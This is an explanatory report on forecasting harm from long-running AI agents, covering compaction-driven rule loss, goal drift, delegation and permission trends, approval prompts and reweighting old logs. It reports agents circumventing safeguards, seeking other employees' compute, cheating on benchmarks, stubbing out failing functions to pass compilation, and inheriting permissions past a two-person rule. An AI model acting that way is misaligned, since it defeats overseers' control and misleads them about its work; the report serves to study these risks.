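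During the pause, the company turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model specifically to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Users can also now inspect more of what the model did.

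OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model tried, without a good reason, to access computing resources that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

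Other forecasters can't take a failure rate from this case, because OpenAI does not say how many runs there were, how long they lasted or how many went wrong. OpenAI also chose the situations it replayed because the model had misbehaved in them, and it cautions that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way again, so a replay without misbehavior could be luck.

### Instructions that disappear during a run

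One reason a model may forget its instructions is that they are no longer in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Hours of actions and results can fill this window. Many harnesses then use a process called compaction, in which the model summarises its work, the history is discarded and the model continues from the summary. A rule the user gave at the start may survive only if the summary repeats it.

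Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this on seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. None of the models broke it with the full history in view. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, and the two worst models did so 59% of the time. For five of the models, a separate model judged whether the summary had kept the rule. Those five never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary didn't.

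Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things the models tend to refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. An evaluation that covered only widely shared safety norms would therefore miss most of the problem. Restating the rule after each compaction took a few dozen words and brought violations back to zero. Compaction also didn't affect rules in the system prompt, because the harness preserved it.

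Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably inflates the headline figure. Models broke the rules 28% of the time when the limit was 15 words, but 7% of the time when it was 300. The sessions were also much shorter than an overnight run.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent had up to six hours to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet or build on the original's code. The harness's prompt for summaries of the agent's work explicitly requested constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted nearly two. Later summaries were based on earlier ones, so a lost rule could rarely be recovered. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules on average, while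 those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

Agents in this benchmark started to cheat before the first compaction, so lost rules don't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

The study also covered 44 real coding sessions, which contained 269 user constraints. Summaries lost 6% of the constraints on what to build, 36% of those on how to work, and 37% of those on what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover constraints on what to build from its own files, but a warning to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation. The study did not measure how often the lost instructions led to damage.

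The true rate of loss could be higher. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that no summariser it tested kept more than 28.6% of users' side constraints in coding runs. Salle and colleagues also counted product descriptions as constraints, but this explains only part of the gap between the two studies, because even the prohibitions in their sample survived 63% of the time.

A clerk might tell the accounting assistant in the evening, "don't pay anyone whose bank details changed this month". By midnight, compaction may have removed this prohibition but kept the list of invoices. A test of 20 actions would probably be too short to trigger compaction, so the assistant would pass.

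### Earlier behaviour that shapes later steps

An agent's own history can cause it to make mistakes, even when the instructions are still in its context. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

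To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the models' histories. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with the length of a history, but they were still prone to repeat the pattern of errors. Models trained to reason before answering were not prone to this, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

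An agent doing real work can't always ignore its earlier actions in this way. If the accounting assistant records the wrong bank details for a supplier at action 50, it may use them at action 1,500 even if its reasoning at that point is flawless. The addition task doesn't capture this kind of error, or the many other ways a step can go wrong when an agent has tools.

An agent's goals, as well as its accuracy, can shift over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio and instructed them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 trading quarters, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score ran from 0, for no departure from the agent's usual behaviour, to 1. Given plain instructions, the models ended with scores of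 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. More forceful instructions reduced the drift substantially in every case.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Agents drifted more when this phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made the wrong investments in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones.

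The models may have drifted because they were copying their earlier behaviour. Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause, since most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of equal length. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers call the evidence for copying only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

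*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But many of these models did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Some recognised the correct goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. A developer who replaces the model behind an agent in the middle of a long project could therefore see problems that the new model never showed in its own test runs.

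Coding agents also drift in some cases and stay stable in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), agents completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a standing instruction, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. GPT-5 mini at first followed an instruction to put speed ahead of a security check, but by the ninth task it was violating the instruction in all ten runs. In the same test, Claude Haiku 4.5 never violated it, and Grok Code Fast 1 violated it in only one run.

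That result shows an alarming failure to follow instructions, but it is less alarming as evidence of harm because GPT-5 mini was disobeying to make the code safer. When it was instructed to favour security and the comments favoured speed, it kept following the instruction. Elsewhere in the study, Grok Code Fast 1 did drift in the harmful direction, sometimes ceasing to anonymise personal data in response to complaints in the comments about lost accuracy.

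Drift also doesn't necessarily keep growing throughout a run. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. A developer who sees violations rise over 12 tasks therefore can't safely assume that they will keep rising at the same rate over 1,200.

### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

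A run can be harmful even if no single action in it is harmful in itself, but the accumulation formula assumes that at least one is. For example, if the accounting assistant may make payments of up to $1,000 without asking, it could pay a forged $20,000 invoice in twenty instalments. Each payment would be within the limit, so a count of forbidden actions would be zero.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for failures that depend on what happened earlier, with more than 2,500 trajectories averaging 14.7 turns. In one scenario, a simulated user starts with a legitimate request, asking an office assistant to summarise a sales report. The user might then ask for individual customers' records, claim that a manager has already approved the request, and ask for the data to be sent outside the company. The simulated user adapts each message to the agent's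 last reply. An action can also be disallowed because an earlier approval has expired.

In preliminary results for 13 models, some failures appeared only after several safe steps. The rate of unsafe completions, in which the agent did something the scenario prohibited, ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Many of the benchmark's users were trying to cause a failure, so these rates aren't estimates of how often agents fail with ordinary customers. The benchmark's fifteen turns are also few compared with a night of unattended work.

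### Do better models make up for longer runs?

The models that run for longest are also among the most capable, and they may make fewer mistakes at each step. If so, a long run may be no more dangerous than a short one for the same amount of work. A 2,000-action run would be as safe as the 20-action run at the start of this section only if p fell from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million, but the risk per action would stay the same even if p did not fall.

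There is decent evidence that models are improving in this way. On the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, the unsafe completion rate was 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22% for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed more of the legitimate work, so its low rate did not come from refusing everything. Newer models resisted the pressure that had caused drift in the share-trading simulation, and OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions for longer. But progress is uneven across companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unsafe completion rate of 41%, compared with 7% for Llama-3.3-70B, an older model.

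The argument works best for mistakes that more capable models tend to make less often, such as a wrong sum or a forgotten rule, and less well for the failures that OpenAI saw. The earlier models had almost no chance of publishing results from inside that sandbox because they stopped trying. The more capable model had a higher p for this hazard, and giving it more time raised the risk further.

Splitting work into short runs also gives people more chances to intervene. A clerk who checks the books after each of a hundred short tasks can catch a wrong account number after the first one. If the assistant instead runs overnight without review, it might use that number until morning. The damage per invoice could be very different even if the risk per action is the same.

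To measure this directly, a developer could give the agent the same two hundred invoices twice, once in a single overnight run and once in twenty batches with a clerk reviewing the work after each one, and compare the losses per invoice paid. None of the experiments above included that comparison.

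## Do people give more capable agents riskier work and broader permissions?

If better models make fewer mistakes, users have less reason to keep them away from important work. A company that let its accounting assistant reconcile petty cash last year might let it run payroll this year. The developer could measure the new agent's error rate perfectly and still underestimate the harm, because the remaining errors would now affect people's wages. Most of the data on whether people behave this way come from Anthropic, which sells the agents and the permission system it studies.

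### A simple model of delegation

Suppose a task is worth V to a user if an agent succeeds and costs the user L if it fails, and the agent succeeds with probability p. A risk-neutral user, who cares only about the average outcome, will delegate the task when

p × V > (1 − p) × L

This is an illustration rather than a finding about real users. For a task worth 100, it gives these figures:

| Agent's chance of success | Largest loss the user will accept | Expected loss on a task with that much at stake |
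|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 900 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 99 |

The better agent fails a tenth as often, but the user will now give it tasks on which a failure does eleven times as much damage. The expected loss on the riskiest of those tasks is slightly higher than on the old agent's riskiest task. Any improvement in p has the same effect, because the largest acceptable loss is pV / (1 − p), which makes the expected loss on the riskiest acceptable task pV. That expected loss approaches V, the full value of the task, as p approaches 1.

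Total losses can still fall when a new agent takes on riskier work, if it is ten times safer on everything the old one already did. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, and a failure would cost 500 on half of them and 5,000 on the other half. The old agent fails 10% of the time, so the company gives it only the first half, where the expected loss per task is less than the task is worth. Its expected losses total 25,000. The new agent fails 1% of the time and gets all 1,000 tasks, with expected losses of 27,500. If only ten tasks had the larger stakes, expected losses would fall from 49,500 to 5,450. In both cases, the old agent's logs would contain no tasks on which a failure could have cost 5,000. To predict whether total harm will rise, a developer needs to know how much high-stakes work users have been holding back.

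The model assumes that the user knows p, that p is the same for every task, that not using the agent is worth nothing, and that the user bears the whole loss. Relaxing these assumptions can lower or raise the risk. Important tasks are often harder, so p may be lower for them, and cautious users will stop well short of the limit. But a user who believes that p is 0.99 when it is really 0.95 could accept an expected loss of 495 for an expected gain of 95. And if nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people, a user who ignores their share will accept a total loss of 99,000. When PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, for example, the car-rental businesses that relied on it presumably bore some of the cost.

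At least one engineer describes his decisions in similar terms. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto told Vorwerck (2026) that he weighs the time an agent saves him against the mistakes it could reasonably make and how catastrophic they would be. The interview appears in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories that Anthropic published.

Users' decisions probably depend more on what they believe about p than on its true value. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studies interfaces in which people can either do a task or hand it to an agent. It draws on earlier research that explained willingness to delegate by motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. In that research, trust correlated most strongly with people's preferences. People also strongly preferred designs in which the AI did not have full control, so even a trusted agent may not get every task that the formula would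 assign to it.

### Risk compensation

Economists and psychologists have studied a similar response to safety measures, known as risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. For example, a driver who feels safer wearing a seat belt might drive faster, losing some of the benefit. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises two explanations. Peltzman attributed the effect to rational economic behaviour in 1975. Wilde proposed in 1982 that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it.

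In a 2000 review, Hedlund concluded that risk compensation occurs in some contexts but not in others. He identified four factors that influence it: how visible the safety measure is, how much effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

Agents seem to meet all four conditions. Developers advertise new models, users can see them succeed, delegating more saves time, and users choose the tasks. But the research is almost entirely about injury and health, where people risk their own bodies, whereas an employee who gives an agent access to the payroll is mostly risking someone else's money.

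The delegation model also makes a weaker prediction than Wilde's theory. Under Wilde's theory, users have a target level of risk, so they would respond to a better agent by delegating more until their total risk returned to that level. In the delegation model, users keep the expected loss on their riskiest task roughly constant, but their total losses can still fall. In the example with ten high-stakes tasks, total losses fell by almost 90%.

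*AI Safety* (2024) takes a related idea to its extreme, arguing that a safety measure is worse than doing nothing if an AI system is sure to fail eventually and the measure only ensures that it will be more powerful when it does. Similarly, a rock climber's chalk is a safety device, but it may help her climb to a height from which a fall would kill her. The paper's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they don't fit the accounting assistant well. Its users can decide not to give it the payroll, and they can keep backups so that a failure does less damage.

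### Permissions widen with experience

Users also decide how closely to supervise the work they delegate. Suppose checking an agent's work costs 5 in staff time and catches every failure. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, checking is worthwhile whenever a failure would cost more than 50. If it succeeds 99% of the time, checking is worthwhile only when a failure would cost more than 500. A sensible user would therefore supervise the more reliable agent less.

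Experienced users of Claude Code grant it broader permissions than new users do. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of these people may have been changing a setting they had never liked.

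The comparison may also overstate how much individuals change. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

The study also found that people supervised complex work less. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced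 users.

Later figures from Anthropic show that users removed permission checks in several ways. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses these checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. As of June, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent run almost any program it can write.

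Lack of time may explain some of this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same research found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, and that work on setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Staff were evidently still supervising their agents, but each approval they waived would have avoided a lot of waiting.

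Permissions can also spread without anyone deciding to widen them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, calls this the overextension of delegated authority, in which access that a user grants for one purpose carries over into other activities. Its example is Amazon's agent Kiro, which inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off. A customer who lets the accounting assistant write to the ledger for the year-end close might forget to withdraw that permission afterward.

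*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a more deliberate system. Agents could earn standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, for instance with a high enough reputation score, while permissions for high-stakes work would adapt to the risk. The system would keep checking whether an agent still qualified and automatically revoke its permissions if it didn't. Permissions would still widen as agents improved, but a developer could use the rules to predict when.

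### Approval prompts catch few dangerous commands

When users do keep the approval prompts, they may not read them. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. (A plan also gives them more to disagree with.)

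To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

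Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic offers in place of manual approval, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. These included almost all of the commands that people caught, so requiring both checks would have stopped only six more.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and none of their own work was at risk. A clerk looking at her own company's ledger would probably read more carefully. But she might also see dozens of prompts a day for months, and the testers' attention faded within one session.

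These results change the numbers in the ledger example at the start, which assumed that a clerk catches every bad command sent to her for approval. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the second release would corrupt about 18 ledgers per million tasks instead of 2, and the third would corrupt about 47 instead of 25. The harm rate would then rise by a factor of less than three instead of more than twelve. When approval catches very little, removing it adds little risk, and most of the remaining increase comes from customers giving the agent more ledger work. A developer who mistakenly assumes that human review was effective for the old release will therefore underestimate the harm that release was already doing and overestimate the effect of waiving approval.

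Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users who had fixed their own default kept it, and business administrators got more time to decide. Switching the default alters many customers' permissions on a single date, even though the model stays the same. Vorwerck reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A developer would find such a shift easier to anticipate than a gradual one because the developer chooses the date.

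### How the work has changed

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how agents' tasks have changed. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people. A model classified each session by the activity that best described its purpose.

| Main purpose of session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
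| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing and data analysis | About 10% | About 20% |

Operating software includes deploying it, configuring it and monitoring it while it runs. An agent is most likely to touch a live system during this work. If a hazard arose only in these sessions, and equally often in each, the change in the mix of sessions would have raised its frequency by half in about six months, even with the same agent and the same permissions.

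The tasks also became more valuable. The researchers estimated what each one would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. In the delegation model, a task worth 27% more justifies a 27% larger potential loss. But the study didn't estimate how much damage a failure would do, which can differ greatly from what the task is worth. An error in a market analysis worth thousands might do no damage, while an error in a two-minute firewall change worth very little might take a company offline.

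In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Many of the accidents with branches and databases came from decisions about how to do the work. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it also made most of the decisions about what to do, compared with about 8 when the user kept control of the details.

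New groups of users also bring their own work. Outside software, the fastest-growing occupations in the sample were in management, sales and law. The study left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. This makes the study less useful for estimating hazards, because agents that run without a person in the session probably get the least supervision.

Delegation has not increased everywhere. Anthropic found in its January 2026 usage report that collaborative use, in which people learn, iterate or ask for feedback, had grown to just over half of conversations in its chat product. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that people in high-adoption countries were less likely to delegate complete tasks than those in low-adoption countries, after controlling for differences in the tasks. These findings are evidence against a simple rule that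 experience leads to delegation, although countries differ in many other ways and a chat product gives people less to delegate to than an agent does.

These figures cover only one company's customers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between automatic review and full access, but its users may choose differently.

### A job that old logs would not contain

Usage statistics sort new work into existing categories, which can hide how different some of it is. In May 2026 a single engineer used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. He describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them.

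Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, with no other improvements to Bun in the meantime. "We never would've done that," he writes. With Claude it took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. At the peak, around 64 instances of the model worked at once.

Logs from an earlier model might have contained thousands of requests to fix individual bugs in Bun. No importance weighting of those logs could have produced a forecast for this project, because nobody would have asked the earlier model to attempt it. The project also created a hazard that a single agent doesn't face. About two minutes into the main run, one instance shelved the uncommitted changes in a folder it shared with others, another restored some of them, and a third ran a command that discards uncommitted changes. These commands are routine for an agent with its own folder,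 but here they threatened the work of every other instance. The disk was too small to give each instance its own copy, so Sumner banned the commands.

When he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The test suite also filled the disk and crashed the machine several times, even after he limited the memory and processing power tests could use.

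Sumner took many precautions. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448, and he monitored the work for most of the 11 days. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the new code and not the reasoning behind it. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and he merged the result only after every test had passed. At that point he was not yet confident enough to release it. In the delegation model, he accepted a more ambitious task but also took steps to reduce L.

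The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. The stakes were still high because Claude Code runs on Bun. In July, Willison found traces of the Rust version in his installation and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

The case can't show how common such projects are. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he had early access to the model. Few customers would spend $165,000 on an experiment. But a developer listing a new agent's hazards could start by asking users which projects they have given up on as too expensive.

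### Does capability cause the shift?

Users gained experience and the product improved during the same months that the models got better, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from capability. Anthropic argues that capability was not the only cause, because the longest turns in Claude Code (a turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop) grew smoothly instead of jumping at each launch.

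People need time to find out what a new model can do, which weakens this argument. Sumner didn't expect the Bun translation to work, and changed his mind only after a few days, when much of the test suite had started to pass. If thousands of users make such discoveries at different times, a sudden gain in capability could produce a gradual rise in autonomy. Anthropic's chart also shows a seven-day average, which would smooth out any jumps.

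Latent Space, an AI newsletter, suggests that the same chart may show an effect of capability. Turn lengths dipped when the user base doubled in early 2026, then rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. One rebound is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if some users respond quickly to a better model.

According to Anthropic's internal figures, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks staff gave it doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could have caused both changes, but so could the staff's growing experience with them.

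There is stronger evidence that the product affects how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated how much Claude decided by itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt.

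Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but that explains only part of the difference. Among sessions that used Claude Sonnet, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the remaining difference may come from the users, since someone who wants to hand over a whole task is more likely to open Claude Code.

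Product changes can also let people use a model they already have for new tasks. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and that it finished at 5 a.m. with three proposed code changes. He credits auto mode with making this kind of work possible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat autonomy as a design decision rather than an inevitable result of capability. A developer could release a stronger model and keep the old permission settings, which would prevent at least some of the shift.

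If trust and product changes account for much of the trend, the mix of tasks and permissions will keep changing after launch. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Customers of the accounting assistant might review every ledger entry in the first month and only half of them by the sixth. If their reviews had been catching mistakes, the harm rate would rise even with the same model and tools. An estimate of hazard frequency therefore needs a date, because one that was accurate at launch could be badly wrong months later.

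An experiment could separate the causes better than these trends can. A developer could randomly assign customers of the same product to the old or new model, then compare the tasks and permissions that each model received over the next few months. None of the studies above did this.

### Signs that users remain careful

Several findings suggest that broader permissions have not made users careless. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users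 leave more than 90% of the steps alone.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask clarifying questions. It does this more than twice as often in the hardest jobs as in the easiest, and these questions outnumber users' interruptions. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

In the same study's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be larger. If these actions were spread evenly, about 15% of 20-action runs would contain at least one, and a run of 2,000 actions would contain 16 on average. In practice they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, and many are harmless. Sending an email to a customer, for example, counts as irreversible.

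Users seem to distinguish between tasks roughly as the delegation model predicts. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that the students gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to other people. When they regretted delegating, they objected more to unauthorised actions than to wrong answers. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from a vendor, although students have less at stake than a company's finance department.

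The engineers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. Kunsman leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Zhou checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they may be more careful than most.

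The most direct evidence on harm comes from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If that ratio held for all sessions, auto mode would reduce total harm unless it led people to run more than 2.6 times as many sessions.

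The comparison may make auto mode look safer than it is, though, because users choose which mode to work in. If many of them, like Kunsman, return to manual approval for production systems, the manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm. The sample also includes only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the two modes differ in how often sessions get flagged, the rates could misrepresent ordinary use.

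Willison, who has no stake in the product, accepts that automatic checks are safer than asking people to approve actions all day. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He responds to stronger models by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would lower the potential loss however much he trusts the agents.

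## How much can the previous model's traffic reveal about the next agent?

If a new release only makes some situations in the previous model's logs more common, a developer can correct for the change. But if customers start bringing work that nobody gave the old model, the logs contain no examples of that work to adjust, and collecting more logs from the old model doesn't help.

### Reweighting old tasks

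The standard correction uses importance weights. The weight of a situation s is how common it is in deployment divided by how common it is in the sample:

w(s) = P_new(s) / P_old(s)

The developer then applies these weights when adding up the harm:

harm rate = Σ P_old(s) × w(s) × P(harmful action | s)

Multiplying P_old(s) by the weight gives P_new(s), so the weighted old tasks can represent the new mix of work. The table applies this to the accounting assistant. The ledger shares follow from the invented figures at the start, and the 1% share for supplier payments in the third release is also invented.

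| Situation | Second release | Third release | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes to the live ledger without asking | 0.2% | 5% | 25 |
| Clerk approves each write to the live ledger | 1.8% | 5% | 2.8 |
| Agent pays a supplier | 0% | 1% | Undefined |
| Everything else | 98% | 89% | 0.91 |

A developer who knew the new shares could forecast the ledger hazard exactly. The second release wrote to a live ledger unsupervised in 2,000 of every million tasks. Multiplying that by 25 gives 50,000 per million, which is the third release's hazard frequency.

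Payments have no weight, because calculating one would require dividing by zero. They lie outside the support of the old data, which is the set of situations with a nonzero probability of occurring in it. Correct weights would average 0.99 over the old tasks instead of 1, and the missing 0.01 is the share of payments among the next agent's tasks. Analysts often rescale weights to average 1, which would hide the gap.

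Reweighting can also go wrong for situations that the logs do contain. Each weight is an activity's share of the new agent's tasks divided by its share of the old ones. The logs supply only the old share, so the developer has to forecast the new one in some other way. The logs may also contain too few examples of an activity. If it made up 1 in 100,000 old tasks and will make up 1 in 100 new ones, its weight is 1,000. In a log of 200,000 tasks, about two examples would have to represent 1% of the new agent's work.

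A developer can hide the missing support by describing situations more coarsely. If "supplier invoices" counts as one situation, the old logs may hold thousands of examples from clerks who asked how to book them. The weight is then well defined, but using it assumes that the agent is as likely to do harm when it pays an invoice as when it explains how to book one.

### The share of work without precedent

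Let e be the share of the new agent's tasks that fall outside the support of the old data. The harm rate is then

harm rate = (1 − e) × r_shared + e × r_new

where r_shared is the harm rate in tasks with a precedent and r_new is the harm rate in tasks without one. Suppose r_shared is 2 per 100,000, e is 1% and r_new is 1 in 1,000. Tasks with a precedent contribute 1.98 per 100,000 and the others contribute 1, so the true rate is 2.98. A developer who forecast 2 from the old data would miss a third of the harm.

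The result depends heavily on e. The other two figures are the same in every column of the table except the last, which shows the result if every task without a precedent ends in harm.

| Share of tasks without precedent (e) | True rate per 100,000 | Share of harm in those tasks | Highest rate the old data allow, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 5% | 102 |
| 1% | 2.98 | 34% | 1,002 |
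| 10% | 11.8 | 85% | 10,002 |

Old data contain no information about r_new, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the missing part of the harm rate, e × r_new, could be anything from 0 to e. If e is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.98 per 100,000 to about 500 times that. Nobody would expect every payment to end in harm, but the evidence against it comes from outside the logs, such as from sandbox tests or experience with clerks who hold company cards. The developer also needs outside evidence to estimate e.

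Oversampling the most worrying old conversations helps a developer measure rare failures. If one conversation in 10 million goes badly wrong, a random sample of a million will probably contain no such conversation. A developer with a large enough archive could draw suspicious-looking conversations 100 times as often and count each as a hundredth of a conversation. If the bad ones all look suspicious, the sample should contain about ten of them. This gives a better estimate of r_shared, but it can't help with payments, because the old traffic contains none to oversample. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures, but accept that it would be insufficient for risks that come from new affordances and that old conversations don't bring out.

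### Replaying old conversations through a new model

An estimate made by reweighting the old agent's logs also assumes that the new agent behaves like the old one. In the ledger example, the second release corrupted the ledger in 1 of every 1,000 unsupervised tasks, and the third does so in 1 of every 2,000. The estimate would therefore be 50 corrupted ledgers per million tasks, when the true figure is 25. A developer can avoid this error by giving the old requests to the new model and observing what it does.

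Deployment simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, replays recent chat traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations and have the candidate model reply to each. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the developer's list. For each kind already on the list, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) labels every reply, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

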